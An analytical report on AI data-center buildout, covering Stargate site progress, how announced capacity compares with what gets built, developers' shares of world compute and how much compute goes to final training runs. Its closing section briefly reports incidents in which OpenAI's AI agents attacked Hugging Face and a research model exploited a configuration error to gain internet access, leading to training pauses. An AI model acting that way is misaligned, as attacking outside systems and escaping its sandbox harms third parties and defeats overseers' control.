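Satellite images can show that a building is finished but not whose models run inside. Cloud companies often keep their customers' contracts secret, and a site can switch users with no visible change, as Colossus 1 did when Anthropic rented it. Epoch AI lists Anthropic, SpaceX's AI business and the coding company Cursor as users of Colossus 2, but how much of the site each one uses is not visible from outside.

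It is also unclear who will use some of the largest planned sites. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, run by the data-center company QTS, would hold a record 3.5 million H100 equivalents by November 2027, but it listed no user. A forecaster could be fairly confident that the cluster would exist without knowing which developer's training runs it would enlarge.

Official audits have not closed this gap. Texas asked developers more than 250 questions, and the governor's order covered ownership, but ERCOT keeps individual answers confidential unless the developer agrees to publish them. By December 3, developers of only six of more than 400 projects had shown willingness to do so, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). The answers ERCOT wants to publish cover electricity, water, noise and location, so the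 tenants would remain unnamed even if every developer agreed.

Epoch AI has to rely on developers' own power disclosures, financial filings and analysts' figures to estimate who uses the world's chips. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* describes such estimates for five frontier developers. They count research, training and inference together, because a cluster that trains models can have the same chips, cooling and power supply as one that answers customers' questions.

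## How much of what is announced gets built?

Permits and satellite images help once a developer has chosen a site, but companies often announce capacity before then. How much to discount those announcements depends on what happened to earlier ones. The best-documented case is Stargate, OpenAI's data-center program, because the partners gave totals and dates at the start and Epoch AI has followed most of the sites since.

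### What Stargate promised

In January 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank presented Stargate at the White House as a joint venture. They intended to invest up to $500 billion over four years in US data centers and power plants (Kimani, *Brookfield, NextEra To Build $100 Billion AI Hub*, 2026). OpenAI also committed to "securing" 10 GW of US capacity by 2029 (OpenAI, *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age*, 2026).

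The announced $500 billion seems to be more than 10 GW would cost. At Epoch AI's rough price of $30 billion per gigawatt of site power, 10 GW would cost about $300 billion, before adding on-site power plants. Crusoe, which built the first site, puts its cost at $19.2 billion per gigawatt including gas plants, against $9–11 billion for a typical building without chips, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Adding that difference brings the total for 10 GW to about $400 billion. The other $100 billion might pay for replacement chips or further sites, but the partners did not say so.

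In late April 2026 OpenAI announced that it had passed its goal of securing 10 GW of computing capacity, with more than 3 GW added in the previous 90 days. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) specifies that these were signed contracts, and The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* adds that 2 GW of the latest 3 GW came from Amazon. A week before OpenAI's announcement, Oracle had said that 200 MW was running at Abilene, Texas, the only Stargate site then in operation. Epoch AI converts that to about 0.3 GW of site power. OpenAI had other rented capacity too, but the total in operation was far below 10 GW.

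### Site by site

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists seven US sites. The table gives their planned site power and the latest status available for each.

| Site | Planned | Latest status | Builder | Chip owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | All eight buildings probably running since November 2026 | Crusoe | Oracle |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Under construction in November 2026 | Vantage | Oracle |
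| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Under construction in September 2026 | STACK | Oracle |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Under construction, nothing running in July 2026 | SB Energy | SoftBank |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Foundations in April 2026 | Vantage | Oracle |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Foundations in April 2026 | Related Digital | Oracle |
| Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 GW | Some cleared land in April 2026 | SoftBank and Foxconn | SoftBank |

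The seven sites add up to a little over 9 GW. About 1.2 GW of that, or 13%, is running, and the share drops to about 10% if we count only the six Abilene buildings that Oracle has confirmed. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene cost roughly $31 billion, which is 6% of the $500 billion announced, and almost half of the four years have passed. Finishing all seven sites would cost around $270 billion at Epoch AI's prices, only a little over half of the announced amount.

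Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* reports that the first building was running in September 2025 and the second in December. It estimates that two more followed around May 2026 and the last four by early November. Cleanview, however, reports that the third and fourth buildings were still not online in June. It also cites reporting by The Information that power and cooling problems took the site offline for days at a time during its first winter. A building listed as "operating" may therefore have done less work than its capacity suggests.

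Shackelford is the next big site. Vantage said it would deliver the first building in late 2026. A state filing lists its completion date as February 2027, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* adds six months for installing and testing equipment, which gives August 2027. These dates can all be right because they refer to handing over the building, finishing construction and running chips, respectively. Epoch AI expects three of the ten buildings to be operating by the end of 2027 and the last in November 2028. Until November, the site had a permit for less than half the power it needs, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*. Texas then approved 620 gas engines with 2.6 GW of capacity.

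The New Mexico project also had problems with its gas supply. In March 2026 the state's land office blocked a pipeline that would have supplied the site, and Cleanview warned that further regulatory disputes could delay the project by years. In September Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* still projected completion in the last quarter of 2028.

Lordstown and Milam have fallen furthest behind their promised dates. In September 2025 OpenAI said that the two sites could scale to 1.5 GW within 18 months, or by about March 2027, and that Lordstown was on track to operate in 2026. Seven months later Epoch AI saw no large-scale data-center construction at Lordstown, which is mainly a factory for servers, and the town had banned future data centers. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* puts Milam's completion at the end of 2028.

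OpenAI has also dropped or paused projects that are not in the table. It gave up an expansion at Abilene that would have taken the campus to 2.1 GW, and Microsoft took the neighboring 900 MW site instead. In April 2026 it paused a British project, citing electricity prices and regulation. That project was to start with 8,000 chips and grow to 31,000. It also dropped a site in Norway. Meanwhile, it added plans for 3 GW in Georgia and about 8 GW in Ohio, so its total planned capacity kept rising.

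### Who paid

The joint venture paid for little of this. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers* relays a Financial Times report that the three partners argued for months over who would control the sites, and that OpenAI has "in practice" abandoned the venture in favor of large deals with individual companies. The venture and the sites were partly separate from the beginning. heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* noted that Abilene and the next 4.5 GW with Oracle were apparently outside the venture, even though OpenAI called them Stargate sites. OpenAI now describes Stargate as an umbrella for its compute strategy.

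OpenAI had wanted to own data centers, but lenders refused to finance such large projects for a company that had never made a profit, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Abandons Own Data Center Plans, Reshuffles Stargate Leadership as Financing Falters*. At most of the sites, a specialist developer borrows to put up the building, Oracle leases it and fills it with chips, and OpenAI pays Oracle to use them. SoftBank was to own the chips at Milam and Lordstown.

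This moves much of the risk to Oracle and the banks. Kimani reports that banks led by JPMorgan struggled for more than six months to sell investors $38 billion of construction debt for Stargate campuses in Texas and Wisconsin, and eventually sold it at a discount. In July, S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to one notch above junk because of its data-center spending. Anyone forecasting whether the 2028 sites will open on time should therefore watch Oracle's borrowing costs as closely as OpenAI's revenue.

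### OpenAI's changing totals

In late 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of about $1.4 trillion in commitments over eight years. The Deep Dive later reported projected compute spending of roughly $600 billion through 2030, which it called sharply lower. Press reports later in 2026 put the total through 2030 at about $750 billion and then $856 billion. Together, the figures look like a sharp drop followed by a recovery.

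| Total | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| $1.4 trillion | 2026 to 2033 | $175 billion |
| $600 billion | 2026 to 2030 | $120 billion |
| $750 billion | 2026 to 2030 | $150 billion |
| $856 billion | 2026 to 2030 | $171 billion |

The averages assume that each period starts in 2026, which the reports do not always make clear. Most of the drop from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion could come from counting five years instead of eight. Growing companies spend more each year, so the last three years of an eight-year plan are the most expensive. If OpenAI's spending rose 23% a year, the first five years of a $1.4 trillion plan would total about $600 billion. In that case, OpenAI may have cut nothing, and $856 billion through 2030 would be well above the original plan.

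Definitions also differ. The $1.4 trillion was a total of commitments, some only loosely binding, while the $600 billion was a projection of what OpenAI expected to spend. Leasing widens the gap because a company that builds a data center pays for it before it opens, while a tenant pays over the life of the lease. OpenAI (2026) says it will pay for its Ohio lease only as completed capacity becomes available. Because the lease lasts 20 years and the first capacity is due in 2028, most of the rent falls after 2030. Switching from owning to renting can therefore lower spending through 2030 without reducing capacity.

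A later end date does not explain the increase during 2026, because the last three totals share the same one. Some of the increase probably reflects new contracts, such as those for Amazon's 2 GW and for Georgia. But without a breakdown of the 43% rise, outsiders can't tell how much came from extra capacity and how much from higher prices or a wider definition of what the total includes. Gigawatt figures with dates are better evidence for forecasting compute than any of these dollar totals.

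### What became of the Nvidia letter of intent

In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent for at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems. Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as each gigawatt came into use. The first gigawatt, using Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips, was due in the second half of 2026. The plan did not become a single 10 GW contract on those terms, and Nvidia reportedly invested about $30 billion in OpenAI in early 2026.

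OpenAI is still buying Nvidia's chips on that scale, but through separate deals for particular sites. According to DataCenterNews, Nvidia put OpenAI's existing and planned commitments at about 12 GW in August 2026. That is more than the letter's 10 GW, although "planned" may include much that OpenAI has not yet ordered. If the 12 GW includes the Ohio campus, that site makes up about two-thirds of it.

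The announced date has held up less well than the announced total. Abilene runs on Blackwell chips, the generation before Vera Rubin, and Epoch AI expects the first Stargate building with Vera Rubin chips to open at Shackelford in August 2027. OpenAI could reach a first gigawatt sooner in other companies' data centers, but not at the sites it announced under Stargate.

### How announcements grow

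The Ohio campus, on the grounds of a former uranium plant in Pike County, is a good example of a headline figure that exceeds the compute behind it. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) and other reports from the same week contain five different sizes for the campus.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 10 GW | New power generation for the site |
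| About 8 GW | IT power under OpenAI's lease |
| 4.25 GW | First phase, with credit support from Nvidia |
| 3.8 GW | Later phase, for which Nvidia has an option to provide support |
| 0.8 GW | Capacity expected in 2028 |

The headline 10 GW figure measures power plants, not computers. Only 8% of it corresponds to capacity with a date before 2030. The rest is scheduled over a build-out that runs to 2032, which OpenAI says depends on infrastructure, permits, environmental reviews and financing. A sincere announcement with a long horizon can still provide almost no information about the training runs of the next two years.

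Capacity figures for other sites also mix different measures. Shackelford has 1.4 GW of IT power, 2.0 GW of site power and 2.6 GW of gas engines. Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* listed the New Mexico site at up to 1.5 GW in late 2025, Epoch AI now gives 2.2 GW of site power, and the developer plans 2.45 GW of fuel cells. Most of the 60% gap between the lowest and highest New Mexico figures probably comes from what each source counted, rather than from growth over the year.

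"Up to" figures describe the largest version of a project. Backers of Stratos, a data center proposed for Box Elder County, Utah, put the complete site at 9 GW and the first phase at 1.5 GW, according to Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution*. Lawsuits and local opposition have delayed even the first phase.

Optional capacity is easy to mistake for firm orders. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA, SB Energy Partner for 8 GW AI Data Center Campus* reports only that Nvidia may later offer support for the last 3.8 GW in Ohio. OpenAI called the 2025 expansion at Abilene "potential" but still included its 600 MW in a total of over 5.5 GW for the sites it announced that day.

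Suppliers also finance their own customers. Nvidia is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, SoftBank's construction arm. It has also reportedly agreed to cover up to $105 billion of SB Energy's losses if OpenAI gives up the lease and nobody else wants the site. Nvidia has a strong reason to do this, because each generation of its chips in Ohio could bring it $150–200 billion of revenue. An order that the seller has insured is weaker evidence of demand than one the buyer could finance alone. But the guarantee makes it more likely that someone will finish the buildings, so it supports a higher forecast of total compute. It matters less for a forecast of OpenAI's compute, because it pays out only if OpenAI gives up the lease.

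Finally, companies announce the same site more than once. SB Energy's Ohio project was announced in March 2026 and again in August, when OpenAI signed as the tenant (Data Center Frontier, *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*). The first 800 MW was due in 2028 both times. The August announcement was real progress, since a site with a tenant is more likely to open, but a tracker that adds up announced gigawatts would count about 8 GW twice.

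### Cancelled, transferred or late

News reports use "cancelled" for several different events, and the distinction determines what a forecaster should subtract.

| Event | World's compute | Compute of the first user |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody finishes the site | Lower, unless the chips find space elsewhere | Lower |
| Another company takes the site | About the same | Lower, unless it finds other space |
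| The site opens later | Lower for a time | Lower for a time |

The best-known scare began in February 2025, when analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled leases for a couple of hundred megawatts. A month later they estimated that it had abandoned projects totalling about 2 GW in the US and Europe over six months. Many investors took this as a sign that demand for AI computing had peaked. TD Cowen also reported that Google and Meta had taken over some of the capacity, so not all of it was lost.

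Microsoft's later spending did not fit the pessimistic interpretation of those reports. Its capex, including finance leases, rose from about $21 billion in the quarter when they came out to $45.2 billion in the quarter that ended in September 2026. It also took over the land beside Abilene that OpenAI had declined. A company with a large portfolio drops some leases while signing others, so its total spending is a much better guide to its plans than its cancellations are.

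A similar exchange took place in November 2026 at Project Matador, a planned campus near Amarillo, Texas. TensorWave, a neocloud, had agreed in August to lease up to 650 MW there, but the deal lapsed when the two sides missed the deadline to complete it. Fermi, which owns the campus, then announced that an unnamed hyperscaler would take 600 MW and pay $200 million in advance, partly for the power connection, but the hyperscaler has not yet signed a lease. TensorWave meanwhile agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 MW from several other data centers by early 2028, according to *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct* on the Russian site ServerNews. A count based on headlines would include one cancellation of 650 MW and two new projects, but if the hyperscaler signs, the campus will have lost at most 50 MW of its planned use.

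Opposition stops some projects. In the best tally for 2026, the research group Data Center Watch found that local opposition had disrupted at least 45 US projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter. *OpenAI promises greater transparency in data centre deals after backlash* (Bass, 2026) describes these projects as "disrupted in some fashion", while *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Tom's Hardware) describes them as blocked. The weaker wording is safer, because a disrupted project may open late or move to another town.

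The $68 billion converts only loosely into power. At Epoch AI's prices, it corresponds to about 1.5 GW of server power if it includes chips, and nearly 5 GW if it covers only land and buildings. Opposition may also grow. Bass reports that Democratic victories in November's races for governor could expose half of the country's proposed AI data-center additions to stricter local scrutiny. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said some of the company's projects might be late.

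Late delivery is the most common problem, and it can affect even capacity that companies have already paid for or promised to customers. The $5 billion shortfall in Microsoft's September 2026 quarter came from late delivery by companies that rent out AI chips. UDN reports that Microsoft now expects some of that capacity in the first half of 2027. At Epoch AI's price for servers and networking, $5 billion buys roughly 0.2 GW, which is small compared with Microsoft's total. Shares of CoreWeave and Nebius still fell about 5% in after-hours trading on the news, because investors assumed that they might be among the late suppliers.

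Delays also change where developers look for compute. Tom's Hardware, citing a September CNBC report, says OpenAI and Anthropic were seeking existing sites of only 20 to 30 MW while they waited for their gigawatt campuses. Small sites are adequate for running models for customers, which could free larger clusters for training.

### A realization rate

The simplest summary of a record like this is a realization rate, the gigawatts operating by the promised date divided by the gigawatts promised. Both numbers have to measure the same kind of power. Abilene's 618 MW of IT power in September was 75% of the campus's IT total, but dividing by the advertised 1.2 GW of site power would give 52%.

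In November 2025 Epoch AI forecast when five sites would each reach 1 GW of site power. The table uses three of those forecasts and two dates from the companies. The November 2026 capacity of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta also comes from Epoch AI. Epoch AI says site power is 20 to 50% above IT power.

| Project | Capacity and due date | Operating on that date | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1 GW, January 2026 | More than 0.5 GW, less than 1 GW | 50–100% |
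| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | About 1 GW, March 2026 | At most 0.95 GW | Under 95% |
| Abilene | 1 GW, July 2026 | 0.6 GW | 60% |
| Abilene | 1.2 GW, end of 2026 | 0.9 GW confirmed, 1.2 GW estimated | 75–100% |
| Milam and Lordstown | 1.5 GW, March 2027 | None by July 2026 | Probably near 0 |

New Carlisle's range is wide because Cleanview dates its first 500 MW to June 2025 and its first gigawatt to March 2026, and gives no figures in between. Fairwater Atlanta's 0.95 GW is its capacity in November, eight months after the forecast date, so its rate for March was probably much lower. Abilene appears twice to show how much the result depends on the date. It missed Epoch AI's forecast by about four months but seems to have met the developers' looser promise of completion in 2026.

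Epoch AI's other two forecasts were May 2026 for Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio and February for xAI's Colossus 2. Prometheus was not among the five largest sites in November, so it had less than 473 MW of IT power, or about 0.7 GW for the whole site, unless Epoch AI has changed how it counts the campus. If we assume Colossus 2 and New Carlisle met their forecasts in full, the five sites together had at most 85% of the forecast 5 GW by the end of July, and probably less.

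Colossus 2 is hard to compare with its forecast because its owner may have installed chips that it cannot yet run. Epoch AI expected 1.4 million H100e there in 2026. Its November figure was about 1.1 million, or 79% of the forecast, and by early December it had raised that to 1.48 million, slightly above the forecast. But Skidmore (2026), in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX's 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*, writes that it is unclear how much of SpaceX's Memphis capacity is operating and how much is only installed. The regional utility connected the site to its grid only around the start of December and did not confirm how much power was immediately available.

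Five or six sites are too few for a reliable average, and they are the biggest and most closely watched in the country. Still, how far along a project was when its date was set seems to matter a great deal. Where buildings were already going up, most of the capacity arrived, usually two to eight months late or somewhat more. The largest site's power has doubled about every ten months, so a forecast that is four months early overstates that power by around a third. Milam and Lordstown had barely started when OpenAI set an 18-month schedule for them, and if Epoch AI's date for Milam holds, that site will be about 21 months late.

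The next large test will come in the last quarter of 2028, when Epoch AI expects five of the seven Stargate sites, totaling 8.1 GW, to reach full size. Shackelford should have most of its buildings running before then. Epoch AI had little site-specific evidence for Milam, so it assumed the usual two to two and a half years of construction and added a margin for delays. A delay like Abilene's would push several gigawatts into 2029.

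## How much of the new capacity trains frontier models?

Even a data center that opens on time may never train a frontier model. Frontier developers own or rent only part of the world's AI chips, and they need many of those to run experiments and serve customers. This leaves a small share for any single final training run, the run that produces a released model.

### Who has the chips

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of the AI compute operating worldwide at the end of 2025. Including the frontier labs inside Google and Meta, the share was probably still under half. Epoch AI warned that these figures are more tentative than its usual data. Both the world total and each developer's share are uncertain.

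To estimate the world total, Epoch AI started from the roughly 20 million H100e that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025 and subtracted those probably not yet installed. That leaves about 16 million H100e running if the delay between sale and use is one quarter, or about 12 million if it is two. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install new hardware, and by late 2025 it needed only weeks. But the delay can be longer than the installation time, because Nvidia can record a sale before the cloud company receives the chips, for example when it sells to a server maker first.

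The quality of the evidence varies by developer. Epoch AI converted the 1.9 GW that OpenAI disclosed into compute, assuming the figure was IT power. If it was the power of whole sites, OpenAI had up to 30% less compute than estimated. The evidence on Anthropic conflicts. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW, about 70% of OpenAI's, while press reports put its 2025 cloud bill at just over 40% of OpenAI's. Both could be right if Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year. Its Amazon chips may also explain part of the gap, because they are relatively cheap and need more power for the same amount of compute. xAI's compute is the easiest to estimate, because most of it was at two sites in Memphis that Epoch AI tracks.

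In September 2026 Epoch AI published newer estimates for all five developers. The last column of the table shows each one divided by the 16 million H100e that were probably running.

| Developer | Compute at the end of 2025 | 90% confidence interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million H100e | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million H100e | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
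| Anthropic | 1.19 million H100e | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million H100e | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI | 0.62 million H100e | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together the five had about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the total. If only 12 million H100e were running, those 6.1 million would be 51%, although a longer delay would also mean fewer working chips at Google and Meta. Their share was therefore probably under half.

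Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, more than any other company, yet its frontier lab, DeepMind, may have had less than OpenAI. Google told investors that just over half of its machine-learning compute in 2026 would go to its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies and runs Google's Gemini models for business customers. DeepMind shares the rest with Google's other services, such as recommendation systems. Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind's work, including Gemini for business customers, takes slightly less than half of Google's total. If new chips follow the same split, less than half of what Alphabet spends on AI chips adds to frontier capacity.

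Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e, more than OpenAI rented. Outside estimates from mid-2025 suggested that around half of Meta's compute ran recommendation systems for ads and content. Meta has credited those systems with much of a 30% yearly rise in time spent on Instagram videos, so it has a good commercial reason to buy chips that will never train a frontier model. It has since emphasized frontier AI more and signed large cloud deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. The frontier share may now be above half, but nobody outside Meta has measured it.

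A developer's share can also change without any construction. When xAI rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, it gave up roughly half of the compute it had at the end of 2025, and Anthropic's compute grew by about a quarter of its year-end level. The deal did not change the five developers' combined share. SpaceX, xAI's owner, has also rented capacity to Google.

Epoch AI does not break down the compute that the five don't use. It says the likely users include smaller developers of language models, companies that run openly available models, and developers of AI for images, robotics and biology.

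Spending forecasts cover new chips, and a developer growing faster than the industry gets a larger share of those than of the chips already running. OpenAI's compute rose from 386,000 H100e to 1.74 million during 2025, a gain of about 1.36 million. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI chips tripled that year. If the capacity in operation also tripled, to 16 million H100e, it grew by nearly 11 million. OpenAI got about 13% of that increase, compared with 11% of the year-end total. Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic to keep growing faster than the industry for now, although their share cannot rise forever.

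### Research or customers

Developers divide their compute between inference for customers and R&D, which covers experiments as well as training. The best available figures for this split are in dollars.

| Developer and period | R&D | Serving customers | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion (74%) | $1.8 billion (26%) | Press reports, with one assumption by Epoch AI |
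| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half | Press reports |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion (60%) | $2.7 billion (40%) | Press reports |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion (66%) | at most $2.4 billion (27%) | Company filing and estimates by Tom's Hardware |

Anthropic's prospectus provides the firmest numbers. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier. Its cost of revenue, mainly the cost of running Claude for paying customers, was $2.38 billion.

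Tom's Hardware, not Anthropic, calculated the percentages. Dividing the whole cost of revenue by the compute bill gives 27%, which is an upper limit because some of that cost may not be compute. Tom's Hardware also estimated that free access to Claude cost at most $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66% of the bill, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

The 66% includes more than training, such as a research team's use of Claude to write code, which does not make the next training run larger. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it divides that compute among them.

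A year earlier, by the same method, at most 44% of the bill went to serving paying customers and at least 52% to training, research and internal use. The customers' share fell even though revenue grew 14-fold. Higher prices, or software that needs fewer chips for each answer, could explain this. But Anthropic says that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. If so, it kept chips for research that it could have used to earn money, at least for a while. That supports the view that frontier developers protect their research when chips are short, although one company's accounts are weak evidence.

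OpenAI has published nothing comparable. It filed confidentially to go public, but its chief executive has said the offering won't happen in 2026. The closest available source is its audited 2025 accounts, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified. According to Cape Fear Advisors' summary, they show $13.07 billion of revenue and $34 billion of costs, nearly half of them paid to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier. Those totals do not separate training from research.

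Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI rely on press reports. For 2024, Epoch AI started from documents that OpenAI showed investors that September, so the figures for the last quarter were projections. Reporters described $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute "amortized" over several years, meaning that OpenAI recorded only part of the research cost in 2024. Epoch AI assumed that this cost was spread over two years, which brings research compute to $2 billion and total R&D compute, including training, to $5 billion.

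Anthropic's draft prospectus allows a rough check of such reports. Epoch AI had used articles in *The Information* to estimate that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, with $4.1 billion for R&D and $2.7 billion for inference. The prospectus gives $7.3 billion, according to *The Wall Street Journal*, as quoted in the newsletter thezvi. The estimate was 7% too low, a small error compared with the others in this section. Only the total can be checked, because Anthropic has not published the same split for 2025.

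### Final runs are a small part of R&D

Developers use most of their R&D compute to test ideas at smaller scales, generate synthetic training data and train models that they never release, rather than for the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers that had published financial accounts before listing on the stock market.

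One study took each Chinese company's R&D compute spending from its accounts. It then estimated the FLOP used to train the models released about a quarter after that spending, converted the FLOP into chip-hours and priced each chip-hour at $1.50 to $3.00.

| Developer | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
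| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%. Denain and Wu considered whether companies behind the frontier can skip some experiments by learning from the leaders, which would leave more of their budget for final runs. MiniMax's share is consistent with this idea, but Z.ai's is not. OpenAI's share matters most for forecasting frontier models because its R&D budget was more than 20 times as large as MiniMax's or Z.ai's.

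All three shares measure spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, because researchers wait between experiments and have to fix failed jobs, while engineers keep the chips in a final run as busy as they can. Final runs therefore probably account for more than a tenth of OpenAI's R&D computation.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, accounted for most of the company's spending on final training runs in the period. Epoch AI estimates that its training used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At around $2 per GPU-hour, the middle of those ranges comes to about $390 million, out of roughly $480 million for all of OpenAI's final runs.

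A training run that uses a tenth of a year's R&D budget can still occupy a large share of the fleet while it runs. OpenAI's compute grew from about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later, so it probably had about 200,000 in the middle of 2024, when it was training GPT-4.5. The middle of Epoch AI's range for the training cluster, 63,000 H100s, would have been about 30% of that, and the low and high ends give 20% and 50%. GPT-4.5 took only about 6% of OpenAI's compute spending over the whole year, because the run lasted around four months and used only part of the fleet.

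The earlier formula for training compute depends on the share of the fleet used during the run. The example set this share at one quarter, which is close to what GPT-4.5 seems to have used.

### Why the split moves

The same chips can train models and serve customers, so a developer can change the split between the two within days, long before any change appears in its accounts.

Serving customers takes chips away from research. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss*, about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage, so demand can jump without warning. Anthropic then has to rent more chips at short notice, turn customers away or slow its research. Outsiders who know how many chips it has still can't tell which it chose.

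Reinforcement learning makes the boundary between training and inference less clear, because the model produces its attempts at tasks through inference, and those attempts are then used for training. Inference also uses less of a chip's arithmetic capacity. Denain and Wu assumed that chips reach 15 to 35% of their theoretical maximum in the main stage of training and 5 to 20% in reinforcement learning. A developer that moves chips from the main stage to reinforcement learning may therefore do fewer than half as many FLOP with the same hardware. Its training compute could fall even if it still used the same number of chips for training.

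Internal use may take a growing share as well. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very fast AI progress, projects that the leading company will eventually use 35% of its compute for research experiments, 20% for generating training data and 5 to 10% for running AI systems that do its research. That leaves about 20% each for training runs and outside customers. The forecast is speculative, but Anthropic's share for training, research and internal use also rose, from at least 52% to at least 66%. The filing does not show whether automated research contributed to the rise.

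### The GPT-5 case

OpenAI is the clearest example of a company whose total compute grew while the compute used to train its newest flagship model shrank. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than to train GPT-4.5. OpenAI's total compute more than quadrupled over 2025, and the press projected that its spending on R&D compute would rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion.

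Epoch AI attributes this to a change in training methods. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times more compute for pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from text, than for post-training, the adjustments that follow. Around September 2024, researchers found more effective ways to scale up post-training. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model that would have needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could perform as well with $20 million and $2 million.

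OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a larger model as well. Epoch AI argues that it lacked the time, because post-training a large model requires a lot of testing and suitable data, and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model.

By mid-2025, OpenAI had around 800,000 H100 equivalents, and a training run the size of GPT-4.5's would have needed only about 8% of them. GPT-5 probably needed less, unless chip utilization was much lower during reinforcement learning. A forecaster who applied the 2024 share to the 2025 fleet would have overestimated the training compute of OpenAI's next flagship model by a factor of four or more.

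Epoch AI expected the effect to be temporary. Post-training compute was growing so fast, by one estimate tenfold every four months, that it would soon match pre-training compute, after which any further scaling would raise the total. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5, but acknowledged that shortages of pre-training data and suitable reinforcement learning tasks could hold the total down. What to count is also unclear. If a developer uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one, the smaller model's official total may leave out much of the compute behind it.

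The largest training run does not necessarily produce the best model. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, while the compute of the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's training compute but did not clearly beat the best models from other companies.

### Decisions not to train

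A developer with enough chips and money can also choose to wait. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so in the second half of 2026 for safety and security reasons.

OpenAI announced its first pause on August 18. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it cited the July attack by its AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It also cited early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's safety rules. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety work.

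OpenAI was training again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company paused training of its most capable models a second time and had AI agents attack its own defenses during the break. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on October 1. The pause lasted 11 days, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use of the models restarted.

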